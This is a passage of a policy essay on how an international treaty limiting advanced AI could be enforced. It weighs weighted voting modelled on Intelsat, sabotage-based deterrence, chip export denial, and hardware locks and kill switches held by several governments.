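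To leave, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards. Both governments would have good reason to refuse these terms. The American government would also have to accept international control of its companies, although Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes its own AI policy as largely voluntary.

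MIRI does not expect the United States and China to sign right away. It suggests they start with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by communication channels, advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of verification. The two governments could then find out how well monitoring worked before relying on it. But none of these steps would show whether either was willing to attack the other over a violation.

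### Votes by weight, or no vetoes at all

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the London-based campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. It begins with national laws and then adds international institutions meant to survive "geopolitical rivalries or rogue development". Its executive summary contains no voting rule and no penalty for a member that breaks the agreement, so it does not settle what would happen if China broke it. Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed an earlier treaty with a similar gap in its preamble. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would allow human-level AI only once "the international community is confident" that people can control it. The preamble does not specify who would decide this if Washington were confident and Beijing were not.

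Weighted voting is one way to decide. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, look to the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The United States began with 61 per cent of the shares. From 1973 no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and an important decision could pass in either of two ways:

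- governors holding two thirds of the weighted votes supported it, including at least four governors;
- all but three of the governors supported it, whatever their weight.

With 40 per cent, the United States could defeat a proposal under the first rule but needed three other governors to defeat it under the second. A similar pair of rules for AI would give the largest members strong influence but let a nearly unanimous membership overrule them, so an accused member could block a finding only with the support of some other members.

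The weights would be hard to agree on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it studied, and China about 15 per cent. If votes were proportional to computing power and decisions needed two thirds, only the United States would keep its veto. China would object, as the Soviet Union objected to Baruch's plan. Giving the two countries equal weights would restore both vetoes, unless the rules also let the other members overrule them.

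Intelsat also had an easier task, because it gave its members a service they wanted and did not have to punish a great power for a military project. MacAskill and Hadshar offer Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project led by the United States, which would be easier to set up among allies than with China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for decades and started a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

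Some campaigners would start with a constitutional convention. *Harnessing AI*, the website of one such initiative, takes the American convention of 1787 as its model for making an AI treaty. That convention got around a veto. Under the Articles of Confederation, any of the thirteen states could block an amendment, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone had stopped a federal import duty. The new constitution could take effect once nine states ratified it.

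Rhode Island held out until May 1790 and joined soon after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it. But it was a small state surrounded by stronger ones. If most of the world adopted an AI treaty without the United States or China, the treaty would not bind the country that stayed out, and the others could not easily force it to join.

The campaigners hope that the United States and China would both join willingly. They argue that preventing the spread of dangerous AI requires almost every country's cooperation, and that AI could create so much wealth that governments would have less reason to compete for it. They also cite a survey in which 77 per cent of American voters supported a treaty. A government could accept all these reasons for an agreement and still insist on a veto over its own punishment.

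### Threatening to sabotage the project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argued that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give the rival lasting dominance, and that knowing this would discourage each government from trying. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

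If China broke the rules, the American government would decide alone whether to act. It might begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move to overt cyberattacks, and finally strike the data centre or its power supply. China could not block the decision, though it might defend the site or threaten to retaliate. To reduce the risk of a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues advised governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

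This approach avoids Baruch's problem of making a great power give up its veto. It could also work before the violator had won, since its purpose is to stop the project rather than punish it later. But if sabotage only sets the project back, the violator can try again, which is the weakness Fred Iklé saw in merely restoring the military balance.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticises the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would have to come earlier, based on intelligence about what a rival might soon achieve. A government could strike too early because it mistook harmless work for a threat, or wait too long because it was unsure. Its rival would also have reason to hide and protect its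 data centres.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without a perfect view of a rival's project. A government that doesn't know exactly where the limit lies has reason to stay well away from it. They added that the other ways of managing the competition also have serious difficulties.

The reply is fair for covert sabotage, because governments have used it before and the victim can choose to play it down. Stuxnet destroyed many centrifuges without starting a war, but it did not end Iran's programme. Threatening to bomb data centres in China or the United States is much less credible. Nuclear powers can credibly threaten each other with milder measures, but these may achieve little, and the harsher ones that might work carry the risk that worried Acheson.

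### Cutting off the supply

Supplier governments can punish a violator without using force by denying it chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes this penalty as part of a wider system. An international organisation would certify countries that regulated AI properly. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. If China lost its certificate, each member would apply the penalties at its own borders, and no vote in the Security Council could prevent this.

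This answers Acheson's first objection better than any threat of war, because governments already restrict trade in this way. It is less clear that they would do so against a country as important to world trade as China. Restricting trade with the United States would be harder still, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and the other suppliers depend on the US government.

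Denying a violator new chips also wouldn't remove the chips it already has. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors would have to find existing chips as well as count new ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside monitoring, however small their share of the total. This was their answer to critics who expected new production to make the old stock unimportant.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose doing more of the enforcement before a violation can happen. They compare this to payroll tax, which an employer deducts before paying the worker. Governments would limit how many chips factories produced, license buyers and keep a register of every chip, so that a forbidden training run would be "logistically and technically infeasible". They do not assume the political will for this exists. Export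 controls and checks on buyers are already in use, but no international body yet runs a chip register or sets production quotas.

Another option is to control where the chips are. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could place important AI facilities in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if a party withdrew. The consultants of 1946 had a similar idea for the Authority's plants. A violator would have to invade the host country to get its chips back. A great power would probably refuse to send its most valuable computers abroad for that reason, and might also fear that the host would favour its rival.

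### Locks that several parties hold

The remaining approach would build the limit into the chips. In the 2025 papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and their co-authors describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules and block anything forbidden. The parties could later change the rules if enough of them approved with digital signatures.

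If loosening a limit required both American and Chinese signatures, neither government could lift the limit on its own chips alone. Each would still have a veto, but the veto would keep the limit in place, much as the snapback rule for Iran let a Western veto bring sanctions back. If China attempted a prohibited training run, no one would have to decide on a punishment, because the chips would block the run from the start.

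Scher and colleagues mention two stronger versions that neither of their main enforcement articles requires. In one, each government could permanently shut down the other's clusters with a kill switch. In the other, chips would need regular licences from several parties and would stop working if any one of them withheld approval. The United States could then refuse to approve a licence without facing a Chinese veto or having to risk a war.

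The longer a licence lasted, the more training a violator could do before the chips stopped. With a 30-day licence, a violator running 100,000 H100s at half capacity could complete more than a hundred times the forbidden amount. A licence that covered a fixed number of operations would allow less forbidden training, but honest users would need new ones more often.

A lock can stop a violator before it wins only if the violator cannot remove it, and this is where the technology is least certain. Some AI chips can already prove to a distant user which software they are running, and at the end of 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that reports roughly where a chip is. But in October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment to extract secret keys from processors that such proofs rely on. A government that owned thousands of chips could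 try far more expensive methods in its own laboratories.

The full system exists only as a design. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that mechanisms requiring changes to hardware are among the least ready for use. Most chips already in data centres lack such a lock, and Scher and colleagues warn that owners could refuse a software update that added one. Their proposal would begin with inspectors who had continuous physical access to the chips, and introduce hardware controls as engineers made them reliable. If Beijing then expelled the inspectors, the other governments would have a warning but would still have to decide how to respond.

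*Treaty-Following AI* describes a similar lock for AI agents. Developers would design the agents to follow a government's instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. Such an agent might refuse to help design a forbidden model or hide a data centre. This is also only a proposal, and a government planning a violation could train another agent without the restriction or give the work to people.

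Whoever holds a kill switch may also hesitate to use it. When ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, one reader worried that the company in charge of the switch would be slow to act because shutting down its own computers would be so expensive, and suggested giving the switch to a regulator. Washington might likewise hesitate to stop computers that Chinese hospitals used, or it might threaten to stop them during a quarrel over Taiwan. If inspectors could not separate those computers from the ones doing forbidden work, the penalty would be too severe for a small breach, and governments would be tempted to use it as a weapon.

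China has already shown that it distrusts chips that the United States alone might be able to disable. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American legislators had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should never have them. A treaty might be easier for China to accept if it gave China the same power over American chips, but the United States would then have to let China switch off data centres on American soil. Neither government has proposed anything like this.
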